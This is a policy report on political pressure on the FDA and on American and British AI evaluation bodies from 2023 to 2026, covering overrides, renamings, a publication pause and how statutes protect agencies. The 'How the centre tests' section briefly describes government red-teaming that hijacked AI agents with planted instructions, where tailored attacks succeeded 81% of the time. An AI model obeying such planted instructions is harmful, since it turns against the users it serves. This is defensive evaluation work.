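Plan B is an emergency contraceptive that works best within 72 hours of unprotected sex. The FDA approved it as a prescription drug in 1999. In April 2003 its maker asked to sell it without a prescription, because women often could not see a doctor in time. That December the FDA's advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour, and 27 to 1 that the company's study of how people used the pills applied to the general population, including adolescents.

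In January 2004, before the reviewers had finished their reviews, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, Steven Galson, told them that the commissioner's office recommended a refusal and that someone above them would make the decision. The reviewers then found five more studies and concluded that younger teenagers used the pills correctly and did not take more sexual risks as a result. The commissioner, Mark McClellan, doubted that the studies were large enough to detect a difference between teenagers and adults, which was a reasonable statistical question.

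The heads of both reviewing offices thought the FDA should approve the switch, and neither they nor the director of the Office of New Drugs signed the refusal. Galson signed it himself on 6 May 2004, citing a lack of evidence about girls under 16 who took the drug without medical supervision.

GAO compared this refusal with 67 other decisions since 1994 about selling prescription drugs over the counter. Plan B was the only application that the FDA refused after its joint advisory committee recommended approval, and the only one whose decision letter the centre's director signed. Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether their leaders had decided before the reviews were complete.

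Galson's reasoning was also new. The FDA normally assumed that evidence about older adolescents applied to younger ones, much like a default in one of the Red Book's inference guidelines. Galson rejected the assumption for Plan B because younger teenagers are less mature, and he admitted to GAO that the agency had never refused an over-the-counter drug for that reason. The FDA replied that senior managers often become involved in controversial decisions and denied that the reasoning was novel. GAO did not examine contacts between the FDA and the White House, so it couldn't establish whether anyone at the White House had intervened.

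The company applied again, to sell Plan B without a prescription only to women aged 16 and over. In August 2005, days before a promised decision, the FDA announced that it might not have the legal authority to split the market by age, although it had recommended doing so, according to the Guttmacher Institute. Susan Wood, who ran the agency's women's health office, resigned in protest. Democratic senators Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray blocked the confirmation of a new commissioner until the FDA acted. In August 2006, the agency approved sales without a prescription to women aged 18 and over.

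Meanwhile, campaigners had sued the FDA, and their lawyers questioned its officials under oath. In 2009 Edward Korman, a federal judge in New York, found that the agency had delayed for political reasons. He ordered it to let 17-year-olds buy Plan B and to reconsider the remaining age limit.

In December 2011, under President Barack Obama, the FDA was ready to approve a one-pill version for all ages, and its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, announced that the science supported this. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered her to refuse, and Obama publicly backed the decision. No health secretary had publicly overruled the FDA on a drug before. Sebelius argued that some girls can become pregnant by the age of 11 and that the company had too little evidence about them.

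In April 2013 Korman called her order "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent". He told the FDA to remove the age limits. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in June, and the FDA approved the one-pill version for all ages, nine years after Galson's refusal.

The reviewers reached the same conclusion under Bush and Obama, so their assessment was politically neutral in this report's sense. The officials who overruled them may have held a view that voters shared, since many parents care whether a 13-year-old can buy emergency contraception without an adult. But the only legal test was whether people could use the drug safely and effectively without a doctor, so the officials had to present their objection as a lack of data. Congress could have set an age limit openly, and voters would have known who was responsible for it.

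### The vaccine guidance of October 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA wanted companies to follow at least half of the people in a vaccine trial for two months after their last dose before asking for emergency approval. Serious side effects usually appear within about six weeks. The White House held up the guidance for around two weeks, because the rule would make it almost impossible to approve a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November.

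The FDA could still publish the two-month rule, because the law requires it to hold advisory committee meetings in public. On 6 October it included the rule in the briefing papers for a meeting later that month. The White House cleared the guidance the same day, although President Trump called the rule a "political hit job". Pfizer applied for approval on 20 November.

The two-month rule was a judgement about risk. Hundreds of Americans were dying of COVID-19 every day, and a shorter wait might have saved some of them if the vaccine proved safe. An elected president could reasonably have wanted a say in that choice. But the FDA had stated its rule before it saw the results and publicly explained the reason, while Trump had an obvious interest in the date.

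### Aducanumab

In 2021 FDA leaders approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, against their advisers' view. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped two identical trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. When more data arrived, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. FDA statisticians were unconvinced, and ten of the eleven advisers voted that the evidence did not show the drug was effective, while the eleventh was uncertain.

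The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. The law allows "accelerated approval" if a drug's effect on a measure like amyloid is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. But FDA officials had told its advisory committee that they were not using amyloid as such a predictor, so the committee never voted on whether it was one. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

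Nobody disputed that the drug removed amyloid. After seeing the results, the leaders had stopped judging the drug by whether patients got better and used amyloid removal instead, a test it could pass. Two congressional committees later criticised the FDA's unusually close work with Biogen, but there is little sign that the White House was involved. Medicare largely refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. RAPS's *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations* recounts that the approval led people to question how the FDA uses its advisers.

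### The COVID vaccine overrides of 2025

On 1 April 2025 FDA reviewers concluded that Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine met the legal requirements for everyone aged 12 and over. Vinay Prasad, whom the Trump administration had chosen to lead the agency's vaccine centre, disagreed, and in May he limited the approval to people aged 65 and over and to younger people at high risk. He placed similar limits on a new Moderna vaccine that month, in a document headed "Center Director Override Memo".

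Prasad argued that COVID-19 had become less dangerous, so "even rare vaccination-related harms, both known and unknown" were now more likely to outweigh the benefit for healthy people. If, for example, a healthy adult has a 1 in 20,000 chance of severe COVID-19 in a season and the vaccine halves it, the vaccine prevents one severe case for every 40,000 people who take it. If 20,000 people in a trial took the vaccine and none had a certain serious side effect, the side effect's true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 6,700, so the trial alone couldn't rule out a harm large enough to cancel the benefit.

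Under these assumptions, the decision depends on how much reassurance people need about harms that nobody has seen. Monitoring millions of doses after approval would reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, called Prasad's decision "a judgment rooted in gold standard science" and denied that it was political. Prasad did make a judgment about evidence, but he also applied a policy on how cautious to be, and he applied it to companies that had already submitted their trials.

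Prasad's predecessor, Peter Marks, had overruled reviewers in the opposite direction in 2024, when he widened the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. A centre director's intervention therefore does not by itself show that politics was involved. Prasad's case drew more suspicion because Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was a longstanding critic of vaccines and Marks had been forced out under Kennedy.

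The memos became public in the approval files, so outsiders could read Prasad's reasons alongside the reviewers'. Publishing them did not reverse the restrictions. Doctors can still give the vaccines to people the restrictions exclude, but CBS News warns that these patients could have trouble with insurance and their doctors may lose some protection from lawsuits.

### The refusal to review a flu vaccine

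On 3 February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, which uses the same mRNA technology as its COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna had compared it with a standard-dose flu vaccine in more than 40,000 adults aged 50 and over. Prasad objected that the company should have compared it with a high-dose vaccine, because that is what older people should get.

The FDA had a sensible point, because a doctor choosing a vaccine for a 75-year-old wants to know whether the new one beats the best alternative, and the trial did not answer that directly. But CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence*, an opinion article, points out that the FDA had accepted the trial's design. The agency had raised the choice of comparison as an issue for the review and had never warned that it might refuse the application. Moderna had also supplied data from another study that included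 the high-dose vaccine.

The law doesn't require the FDA to publish a refusal like this, so the internal dispute emerged through the press. CIDRAP's *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna’s application* cites a report that Prasad had overruled career scientists who were preparing to review the vaccine, while HHS said staff had reached a range of conclusions. David Kaslow, the head of the vaccine office, had written a memo arguing against the refusal, according to BioSpace's *Makary, Prasad Under Fire as FDA Turmoil Reaches President Trump*.

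The FDA reversed its decision within about two weeks. It agreed to consider ordinary approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for older people, with a further study after the vaccine went on sale. AJMC's *FDA Reverses Course, Will Review Moderna’s mRNA Flu Vaccine* (2026) attributes the change to talks with Moderna and the new plan. But BioSpace relayed a report, based on two anonymous sources, that President Trump had complained to Commissioner Marty Makary about the agency's handling of vaccines. If his complaint made a difference, an elected official helped to correct an appointee who had overruled the scientists. That would somewhat support the democratic position, though Moderna could hardly have relied on the president to intervene.

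In June, the FDA's advisers voted 9 to 0 that the benefits of Moderna's flu vaccine outweighed its risks for people aged 50 to 64, and they also unanimously supported it for older people (Alvarado 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). The FDA approved it on 5 August. The trial had found 26.6% fewer cases of flu with this vaccine than with the standard-dose vaccine (Shroff 2026, *mFlusiva becomes the first mRNA influenza vaccine approved by the FDA*). Officials could have approved or refused the application without changing that figure.

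By August, Prasad and Makary had both left the agency. The White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner in November, and Democrats will probably have a say in choosing the next one because they take control of Congress in January (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Kennedy then named an ally, Sara Brenner, as acting commissioner (PBS News, 2026, *RFK Jr. names ally and MAHA supporter Dr. Sara Brenner*).

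### A policy without a scientific finding

In October 2026 HHS found a way to change policy without the agreement of the FDA's scientists. Kennedy wanted to let specialist pharmacies sell several injectable peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take to build muscle or heal injuries. HHS first asked the FDA to draft a regulation adding them to a list of substances that these pharmacies can safely use. FDA officials warned that the scientific staff had serious safety concerns and would not support the regulation.

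HHS instead told the FDA not to enforce its rules against pharmacies that sell the peptides. This account comes from six anonymous sources cited in *FDA scientists opposed the Trump administration's move to ease peptides access* (Perrone, 2026). FDA staff helped add some precautions, such as buying ingredients from registered factories and collecting reports of side effects.

The scientists did not stop the policy, but they avoided certifying the peptides as safe. Kennedy has argued that people will otherwise buy unregulated products from abroad, and officials can defend the policy on that ground without claiming that the peptides work. This is close to the separation that supporters of a measurement-only body want. It leaves patients with drugs that the FDA has never found safe or effective, but they can at least find that out.

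### What AI evaluators could borrow

Because the FDA had applied the same legal standard to dozens of other drugs, GAO could show that the Plan B refusal was unusual. The public learned of the 2025 overrides from the published files and of the 2026 refusal from the company and the press. Lawsuits eventually forced the FDA to allow the sale of Plan B without age limits, and they gave judges access to testimony that GAO did not have.

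AI evaluation bodies have much less of this:

| Body | Legal standard for a model | Written file | Right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for comparison | Drugs must be safe and have "substantial evidence" of benefit | Published for new drugs it approves, including internal disagreements | Companies and others whom a decision harms |
| American centre | None | Publishes some reports, with no duty to include disagreements | Little to challenge, because it makes no binding decisions |
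| Britain's AISI | None | Publishes some reports, with no duty to include disagreements | Little to challenge, because it makes no binding decisions |
| EU AI Office | Duties under the AI Act, including for "systemic risk" | The Commission must give a company reasons for a binding decision | Companies can go to the EU's courts |

The EU has the closest equivalent, but its definition of systemic risk leaves officials more discretion than the FDA's standard for a drug trial. The EU's enforcement powers over AI models are only a few months old, so courts have had little chance to clarify them.

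The American and British bodies could adopt the FDA's rules on review files without becoming regulators. Evaluators could sign their reports, record disagreements and keep a version that managers cannot alter. Some material would have to stay secret, but an outside reviewer with a security clearance could still check whether someone had changed a conclusion.

A file would not have been enough in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, because the Commerce Department made the decision, not the evaluators. American export-control law exempts most such decisions from the ordinary court review available to the people who sued over Plan B.

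## AI evaluation bodies through changes of government, 2023 to 2026

The American and British AI evaluation bodies have each already passed from one governing party to another. The American centre has served a Democratic and a Republican president and has had three names. The British institute opened under a Conservative government and has served Labour since July 2024. Each new government kept the body it inherited but changed what that body looks for.

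The American centre has never controlled all five decisions in an evaluation. Other officials have always decided on thresholds and consequences. The centre's own work has changed most in the choice of models and in what it publishes:

| Decision | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to early 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 to May 2026 | CAISI and CAISSI since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | Leading American models, for biology, cyber, software and safeguards | Similar subjects, plus Chinese models and the official narratives they repeat | Similar subjects, with no published results on narratives |
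| How to test | Benchmarks and attempts to break safeguards, partly with Britain | Much the same, plus more private benchmarks and automated attacks | Much the same |
| Threshold | None of its own | None of its own | The NSA director sets a classified one |
| What follows | Developers may fix problems | Developers may fix problems | Developers may also offer the government early access |
| What to publish | Results for two American models, and guidance | Results for Chinese models, and guidance | Results for Chinese models, and guidance |

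### Three names for one centre

President Biden signed a broad order on AI in October 2023, and his administration announced the AI Safety Institute two days later. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised Biden on economic policy. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their new models. By the end of the year it had published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it tested with its British counterpart.

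The institute had supporters in both parties but little legal protection, because much of its direction came from a Biden order that Trump had promised to repeal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), the Republican senator Mike Rounds liked that NIST provided technical services to the whole government. Ted Cruz, who was about to chair the Senate's commerce and science committee, was a vocal critic of the order. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, wrote that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or another attempt at censorship. But he thought a Republican administration would find it easier to do focused work on the major risks.

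Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. Developers no longer had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations or the results of their safety tests, but the institute remained open. Kelly left in February. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and prioritized reducing "ideological bias".

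Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of" national security, as quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, reported at the time that his new mandate made CAISI the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. The mandate kept the voluntary agreements with developers.

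The mandate also requires staff to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task that NIST still lists. This is advocacy rather than measurement, and a foreign laboratory has some reason to be wary of comparing results with a centre that also argues for its own country's companies.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump signed an order in September 2026 telling every federal agency to replace "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. By October CAISI had become CAISSI. This second renaming had little to do with the centre itself, and the opening points of its mandate are nearly the same as in 2025, apart from the new term.

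*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a nationwide grounding of flights. The term "super intelligence" could mislead readers of test reports because developers usually reserve it for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, whereas CAISSI tests existing models.

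### Directors and staff

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. The first was Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove him four days into the job. Mitchell's account in *SCOOP* (2026) differs slightly: Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the Commerce Department chose someone else.

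MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department spokesman praised the "scientific leadership" of Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, when announcing the change.

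An administration could reasonably worry about a director judging his former employer's models, but the usual remedy is recusal. The centre also already employed people with similar histories. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, still led its AI safety work in July. Burns left too soon to have influenced any test, so his removal is evidence of political control over appointments but not over test results.

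Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He took over in late April and had resigned by 20 July, for reasons that remain unclear. Democrats in Congress later sent a letter asking why the White House had "ousted" him, but in the same letter they also described him as having resigned. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of the centre and still held both jobs in November.

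Turnover has been lower among the specialists than among their directors. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was testing models and doing research as it had since the Biden administration. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News described departures from the centre but gave no numbers, so it is hard to tell how much of the original team remains.

The centre is also small. In 2026 it had about $15 million to spend, made up of its regular $10 million and part of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that $15 million, and the Associated Press puts it at about eight times the centre's regular budget. Together, these comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

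Funding may explain some differences that look political. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents released with their leading models in mid-2026, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The British institute has more than three times as many staff. CAISI may also have found problems that the companies did not attribute to it.

### What the centre looks for

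The clearest political instruction about which subjects to cover came in July 2025, when the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It does not belong to the centre, and NIST published it in January 2023, before the centre existed.

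The framework advises organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion when they decide who will manage AI risks. A companion document from 2024 lists twelve risks of generative AI, including harmful bias, environmental damage, and threats to "information integrity", such as misinformation. NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework among its future work in slides for an advisory committee in March 2026.

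Deleting these subjects would not change any measurement, because the framework contains advice, not test results. A company that follows the revised version may never check whether its chatbot spreads false claims about vaccines, but if it does, it should get the same result as before. The framework would remain politically neutral in this report's sense, though the questions it covers would have changed with the government. The old text also reflected political choices, since people disagree about how much diversity should matter in choosing a risk team.

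The administration dropped misinformation as a general concern but kept misinformation from China as a research subject. Its action plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results.

Most of the centre's work on national security continued. The institute's 2024 tests of American models covered biology, cyberattack, software development and safeguards. CAISI examined all four in some form when it tested a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in July 2026. In November 2024 the institute had set up a taskforce, TRAINS, to share expertise on national security risks with the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce continued to expand after the institute was renamed in 2025.

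The agreements with companies also survived, with new terms. NIST reported in September 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed security problems that CAISI and the British institute helped to find. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the action plan. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

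Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. Testing continued, so the removal may have affected only what the public could read. Outsiders cannot compare the old and new agreements, so they cannot tell whether the renegotiation changed what the centre may test or publish.

### How the centre tests

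The centre's methods continued with little disruption when Trump succeeded Biden. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published experiments on hijacking AI agents with planted instructions. Evaluators had been using a standard set of attacks, the best of which succeeded 11% of the time against one model. The centre developed new attacks with British help, and these succeeded 81% of the time. A model that looks safe against familiar attacks may therefore be easy to hijack with an attack designed for it.

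After the change of government, CAISI built on that finding, which came from research on an American model under a Democratic president. It created its own simulated office, with emails, calendars and documents, and an automated system that tries many attacks and keeps improving the best ones. It used the simulated office to test DeepSeek's models in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026, and these tests helped produce unwelcome findings about the Chinese models.

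In May 2024, under a Conservative government, the British institute released Inspect, a free software package for running evaluations. CAISI used Inspect in 2026 to run ExploitBench, the test of browser attacks that it also used on Kimi K3.

The centre has replaced many of its benchmarks as they became too easy for newer models, but its statistical method lets it compare models that took different tests. Suppose an older model solves half of the old tasks and a quarter of the new ones. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on the old tasks and 1 to 3 on the new ones. On CAISI's scale, where each 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, the new tasks are 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points, harder. A newer model that solves half of the new tasks is about 191 points better than the older one, even if it never tried the old tasks.

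When benchmarks change, results can be compared with earlier years only if some models are run on both the old and new tests. A new administration could therefore break the comparison by replacing every benchmark at once, without changing any scores. CAISI kept the link by still using results from Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles that the Safety Institute had used in 2024, for its 2026 charts.

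The centre's written guidance changed more than its tests. In January 2025 it released a second draft of its advice to developers on preventing misuse of their models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024) invited comments until 15 March, almost two months into Trump's term. NIST does not list a final version among the centre's releases. The next two publications in the same series, AI 800-2 and AI 800-3, cover running benchmarks and analysing the results.

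This fits Kratsios's call for NIST to return to measurement, but the centre still advises developers. Under its newest name, it published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during model training and testing. In the March slides, NIST also promised guidelines to help developers stop rivals from copying a model's abilities by training on its answers.

### What the June instruction stopped

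On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new order on AI security. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the newspaper relied on unnamed sources and identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. The newspaper expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. Some people in the administration thought the order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

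The centre nevertheless kept publishing. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July, and the centre later assessed GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The centre also published the guidance on incidents and a draft on measuring uplift. The Associated Press's report in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" was too broad.

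The guidance is easier to explain, because the Journal described a pause in reports about particular models, which probably didn't cover advice on testing methods. One draft that people cite as evidence of continued publication, the guide to automated benchmarks, came out in January, and NIST had stopped taking comments on it by the end of March. Another was the TEVV-Athlon framework, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) attributes to NIST as a whole.

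The three assessments of particular models that appeared after June are harder to reconcile with the instruction. All three concern Chinese models. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the pause or lifted it for them by mid-July. Nobody has published the instruction, so outsiders can't tell which.

A short pause would have been hard to notice because CAISI's evaluations were normally several months apart. It published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, of Kimi K2 Thinking in December, and of DeepSeek V4 Pro the following May. The GLM-5.2 report came out only 38 days after the Journal's story.

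The gap for American models was already much longer. NIST lists no separate assessment of an American model since the joint tests with Britain in late 2024, although the reports on Chinese models include American ones for comparison. Separate public reports on American models had therefore stopped about 18 months before anyone ordered a pause. The June instruction may have kept the centre from resuming them, but it did not cause the gap. Two reports in 2024 are also too few to show that the Safety Institute would have kept publishing them under a Democratic president.

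NIST said in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that developers had not yet released. By then CAISI had published about five: the two joint tests of 2024 and its reports on DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. At least 35 had therefore stayed private before the instruction to stop publishing. Some accounts exaggerate how many were public, including The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which claims that CAISI had already published more than 40.

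Evaluation bodies can have ordinary reasons to keep results confidential. A company may not want rivals to read about an unreleased model, and NIST lists confidential sharing of results as part of its agreements with developers. But a government can also use confidentiality to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders could not tell which reason applied.

### Protests from both parties

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, before the GLM-5.2 report appeared. He accepted that the NSA should test for dangers to national security, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open results help other researchers and that CAISI's report on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about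 insecure Chinese models.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. In the letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked about the loss of both directors, the missing information about company agreements and the block on assessment reports. His main complaint was that CAISI no longer published results on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to study under the action plan. He asked for a reply by 1 September.

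The June instruction cannot fully explain that omission, because CAISI had already left narratives out of its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI may have dropped the subject to save time, because the results were hard to defend, or because an official asked it to, but nobody has given a reason.

Budd and Khanna both wanted the centre to publish more, so its work had support in both parties eighteen months after the change of president. Both also stressed the threat from China. Neither argued strongly in his letter for publishing unfavourable results about American companies, and a public testing body would probably have the fewest allies when it published such results.

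### Moving closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed this to The Information, which cited a White House official. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. The official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

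The Associated Press's November story about an informal reporting line relied on two former officials and did not name the White House office involved. The story may describe a looser version of the October plan or a separate arrangement. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. The centre is still legally part of NIST.

There is a reasonable case for moving CAISI closer to the president's advisers. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June, CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among the advisers. Independent measurement is not very useful if nobody consults it, and staff who work next to the advisers might at least be present when such decisions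 are made.

The plan would also weaken the separation that Kratsios had recommended. The NSA director already has to consult him and Cairncross on the threshold for dangerous cyber ability. If CAISSI's senior staff also report to them, the same two officials will influence both the threshold and the people who measure whether models exceed it. An official who wanted to clear a favoured company's model could then press for a higher threshold or an easier test, and an easier test would be harder for outsiders to notice.

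Cairncross also reportedly helped order the pause in publication. He may have been worried about giving attackers useful information, so the pause does not mean that he would interfere with a score. But staff under him might hesitate to press to publish a report he wants to withhold.

### Britain and South Korea

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the British institute in November 2023 from a taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. Labour kept the institute and its technical leaders after winning the July 2024 election. Jade Leung, who joined under the Conservatives, was still its chief technology officer in 2026. Labour had promised binding rules for companies that make the most powerful models, but the institute still needs those companies' consent to test models before release.

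In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to study criminal uses of AI. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but this was not entirely true, because it had previously tested models for bias. It has continued to study some social effects, including whether chatbots can change people's political opinions.

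Kyle's decision is hard to attribute to the change of party, because he acted seven months after Labour took office but less than four weeks after Trump did. British ministers may have wanted to keep working with an administration that disliked the word "safety", or may have wanted the institute to concentrate on attacks and weapons. In either case, politicians narrowed the institute's subjects, but there is no public sign that they interfered with its tests.

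The institute's publications became more informative under Labour. In May 2024 it published results for five models without naming them, but its joint reports with the Americans that winter named the models and described the tests in detail. In July 2026, while CAISI's right to publish was in doubt, UK AISI published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and announced that it would test Kimi K3 in the same way.

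The British institute is at least as close to political leaders as the American centre. It is part of a government department, and Leung also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer presents these links as a source of the institute's influence. A scientist who takes findings to the prime minister has a different role from a political official who manages scientists, but both arrangements depend on trust, because a prime minister could also pressure an adviser.

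South Korea's government opened an AI safety institute inside a public research organisation in November 2024, under the conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol. Yoon declared martial law a week later and lost office, and Lee Jae-myung, from the opposing party, won the election of June 2025. The institute continued under Lee, and a law that took effect in January 2026 gave it a firmer legal basis. Because the institute opened only days before the crisis, there are no earlier results to compare with its work under Lee.

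### Whether anyone altered a result

No public evidence shows that a politician or appointee has altered a score or conclusion from the American or British institute. The critics quoted by the Associated Press feared this could happen under the new reporting arrangement, but none described a case.

This is only moderately reassuring, because outsiders can check few of the centre's results, mainly those for downloadable Chinese models. The British institute has tested two of these models itself, and a large disagreement with CAISI would have been a reason to look for errors or interference.

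Published results sometimes disagree for technical reasons. On 8 July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% (±0.9 points) on ExploitBench. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI reported a score of 24% for the same model on the same benchmark. They did not explain the difference alongside the second figure, but they may have used different settings or counted partial successes differently. Political pressure is unlikely to explain the gap, because the later figure makes the Chinese model look stronger, but readers cannot rule out an error in either score.

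Officials can also mislead the public without altering any results, by choosing which ones to release. Suppose a laboratory compares ten American models with ten equally capable Chinese ones. The American model would come out ahead by chance in about five of the comparisons, and publishing only those five would make American models look consistently better. Officials have a motive to release such results, since Lutnick used the Kimi K3 assessment to declare that the United States still led in AI. CAISI's favourable findings about GLM-5.2's security and V4 Pro's cost suggest that nobody is withholding every result that favours a Chinese model. But NIST has given only the total number of evaluations the centre has completed, not a list, so outsiders cannot tell which results are missing.

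## Which protections have worked

The American centre has survived a change of president with little legal protection, and its supporters have proposed several kinds. A government can close an evaluation body, or keep it open and change what it tests, publishes or finds. Researchers know much more about closures because they can count closed agencies but not softened reports.

### A founding statute

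Congress can create an agency by law, or a president or department head can create one by order. A later president can undo the order without Congress, but normally only Congress can abolish an agency created by law.

American agencies created by law were about half as likely to close in a given year as those created by executive action, the political scientist David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He studied 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251, or 59%, had closed by the end of the period. The yearly risk of closure was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the White House.

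The American centre had poor prospects by these measures. The Biden administration created it without a law while Republicans held the House of Representatives, and in January 2025 it came under a Republican president and Congress. Multiplying Lewis's last two figures gives a yearly risk of closure more than three times as high as before. The centre survived. Although it was renamed twice, Lewis would not have counted this as closure, because he excluded agencies that had only changed names. By the same figures, its risk should roughly halve in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress.

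In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) examined agencies that Congress had designed to resist presidential control. He modelled the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so a feature with coefficient *b* multiplies the expected lifetime by *e*^*b*. An agency created by executive action, with none of the other features in his model, had about an even chance of lasting 9.6 years, compared with about 15.6 years for an otherwise identical agency created by law. The ranges in the table follow from his standard errors.

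| Feature | Multiplies expected lifetime by | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Law excludes it from presidential reorganisation | 11.6 | 2.6 to 52 |
| Budget avoids normal White House review | 4.1 | 1.5 to 11 |
| Law limits how many leaders may come from one party | 3.2 | 1.1 to 9.4 |
| Created by law | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Leaders have fixed terms | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Protection from reorganisation has the largest estimated effect, but the range is very wide, and the protected group includes every cabinet department, which few presidents would try to abolish. Presidents have also lacked special power to reorganise agencies since the 1980s, so they need Congress's agreement to reorganise any agency established by law. The evidence is weakest for fixed terms, where the data are compatible with no effect.

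Congress may protect the agencies it already likes, and those might have lasted without protection. Lewis tried to account for this by controlling for the type of work an agency did and whether government was divided when it was created, and his results held. But he measured how long agencies lasted, which is weak evidence of whether they kept producing honest work.

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen's *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* also finds that design mattered for bodies from President Franklin Roosevelt's first term, but that its effects changed over time. Carpenter and Lewis's *Political Learning from Rare Events* argues that politicians hesitate to close an agency because closure is costly and hard to reverse, and that they learn only gradually whether it is failing. An agency's risk of closure therefore doesn't simply fall with age.

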